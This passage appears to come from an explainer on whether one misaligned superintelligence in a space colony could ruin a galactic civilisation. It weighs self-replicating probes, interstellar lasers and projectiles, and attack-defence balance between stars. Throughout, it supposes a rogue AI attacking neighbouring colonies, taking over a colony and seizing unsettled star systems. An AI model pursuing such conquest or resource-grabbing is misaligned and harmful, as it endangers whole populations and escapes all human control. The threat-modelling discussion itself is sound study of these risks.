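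Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, replied in the comments on Stone's post that Stross's probes kill civilisations before they become advanced. An advanced civilisation could watch for probes building weapons and destroy the weapons in time. A rogue agent that arises late, among colonies with their own superintelligences, would face many advanced defenders.

An invented example shows how large the defenders' advantage could be. A one-tonne probe reaches a colony whose machines weigh a million billion tonnes. If the probe and its copies double their total weight every year, they need about fifty years to match the colony, even if the colony stops growing. After twenty years they weigh a million tonnes, a billionth as much as the colony's machines. Their mining and building give off heat, which the defenders have decades to notice.

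They may also see the probe coming. It has to slow down before it can land, and a braking rocket points its exhaust towards its destination. Millidge adds that a magnetic sail, which brakes by dragging against the thin gas between the stars, would give off radiation too.

Whether a rogue AI would attack other colonies depends on its goals. The commenter who raised killer probes thought it very unlikely that every misaligned AI would hunt down small remnants of humanity, though one that wanted to turn all available matter into computers would have a reason to. Millidge argues that even this kind of AI would usually leave strong neighbours alone. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, for example, ends up with fewer if a conquest uses more resources than it yields. This reasoning wouldn't apply to an AI that wanted destruction for its own sake.

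### Attack and defence between the stars

Stone argued in 2025 that destructive power outpaces defence, partly because nuclear weapons could destroy within an hour a country that took centuries to build. Lasers are another example, because the beam arrives at the same time as the first light that could warn of it. In a 2024 comment on Rendall's essay, Stone argued that this favours whoever strikes first.

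But the nuclear example depends on cities staying where they are and missiles reaching them within minutes. Rendall answered that most scholars who find the concept of an attack-defence balance useful think it tends to favour defence on Earth, and that distance should strengthen the defender. Finnveden's best guess was also that defence wins. To destroy something far away, an attacker must concentrate energy on a very small spot, and the defender can spoil the attacker's aim by moving at random.

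Millidge develops this argument most fully, for a war between the Milky Way and the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. Neighbouring colonies would be much closer, so the figures below compare the two distances, assuming an infrared laser with a lens 1,000 km across and a projectile moving at 90% of the speed of light.

| | 10 light years | 2.5 million light years |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the attacker's information when the beam arrives | 20 years | 5 million years |
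| Distance a drifting habitat is off course if it changes speed by 1 metre per second | 630,000 km | 160 billion km |
| Radius of the laser's spot | 115 km | 29 million km |
| Longest possible warning of the projectile | 13 months | 280,000 years |

The spot sizes come from the standard formula for beam spread, in which the radius is about 1.22 times the wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the lens. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of Millidge, uses this formula to argue that lasers between galaxies are much harder to build than Millidge thinks. But between neighbouring stars, the formula gives a spot small enough for a laser to be a serious weapon.

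A habitat that keeps changing course would still be very hard to hit from ten light years away, because the attacker would need about 30 million shots to cover everywhere it might be. A planet can't easily change course, so Millidge's ideal defender lives in billions of moving habitats and treats anything on a predictable orbit as expendable. A colony on a planet's surface would be much more exposed, even if it had an excellent AI.

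Another commenter on Rendall's essay, who uses the name Arepo, thinks lasers are less of a threat than this suggests. An attacker firing from close range must first travel there, and the defenders can see it coming. From far away it needs a huge lens, which is visible and open to attack while it is being built. If the lens takes five years to build, light from the start of the work reaches the target five years before the beam does, whatever the distance. The target could use that time to put a much smaller mirror in front of whatever it most wants to protect. Arepo also cites an estimate that lasers are effective against anything able to react only up to about one light second, which is less than the distance to the Moon.

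But the warning might be hard to recognise. Millidge points out that a giant laser can have peaceful uses, such as sending power between stars, so neighbouring colonies might have watched it for centuries without alarm before a rogue agent took it over.

Projectiles can correct their aim as they approach, which makes them better than lasers against moving targets. But they travel more slowly than light, so the defenders may see them coming, and pushing one slightly off course is enough to make it miss. The anonymous critique objects that this takes more than a nudge, and estimates that deflecting a million-tonne projectile would take about 10^20 joules. Accelerating the same projectile to 90% of the speed of light takes about 10^26 joules, a million times as much, so the defender would still have a large advantage. Noticing a cold, dark object in time is harder. At 99% of the speed of light,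 a projectile from ten light years away would arrive only 37 days after the light from its launch.

Millidge accepts that attack and defence are much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars than between galaxies, with defence having only a small advantage. The critique also calls Millidge's reasoning circular for assuming two equal sides, but agrees that defence probably wins between galaxies. A rogue agent that has just taken over one colony would usually be the weaker side, with one star's resources against older neighbours. It would be much more dangerous if it took over the largest colony in the region, or if its neighbours were young settlements that had built no defences.

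By February 2026 Stone had come to think that basic physics would settle the question in favour of defence, although the size of the advantage was hard to estimate. Stone still put the chance that some disaster could destroy a whole galactic civilisation at between 20% and 70%, depending on the day. But Stone now thought self-replicating probes might be easy to stop, unless someone released them in uninhabited space and they had time to grow.

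This change removes much of the support for the claim that one misaligned superintelligence would ruin everyone. Ord's phrase "almost completely correlated" seems right for planets around a single star, where ships can cross the system in years and a rogue agent could reach every other settlement before it had prepared. The phrase seems too strong for well-defended colonies around different stars, if they are careful about what software they accept.

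### What a strong defence would not prevent

None of this would help the people in the colony where the AI went wrong. Their neighbours' defences would protect only the neighbours' own star systems, and a rescue fleet would arrive years too late and face an AI that had prepared for it.

The defender's advantage would also protect a rogue AI. Aviel Parrack, commenting on Stone's post, pointed out that if defence beats offence, outsiders can't stop atrocities inside a colony. Its neighbours might agree that torture on a vast scale justified a war but have no way to win it.

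Nor could any colony defend itself against vacuum decay, if a rogue agent were able to trigger it.

Finally, it could take star systems that nobody had settled yet. A colony at the edge of settled space might have thousands of empty systems within reach, and nobody there would notice a probe during the decades when it was still weak. If the rogue agent's probes travelled at 90% of the speed of light and the settlers' ships at 50%, the probes could reach nearly six times as much space in the same time. Millidge expects whoever settles a region first to keep it, because latecomers can't dislodge them. That would apply to a rogue agent too. By the time settlers met it again, it might control far more stars than they did.
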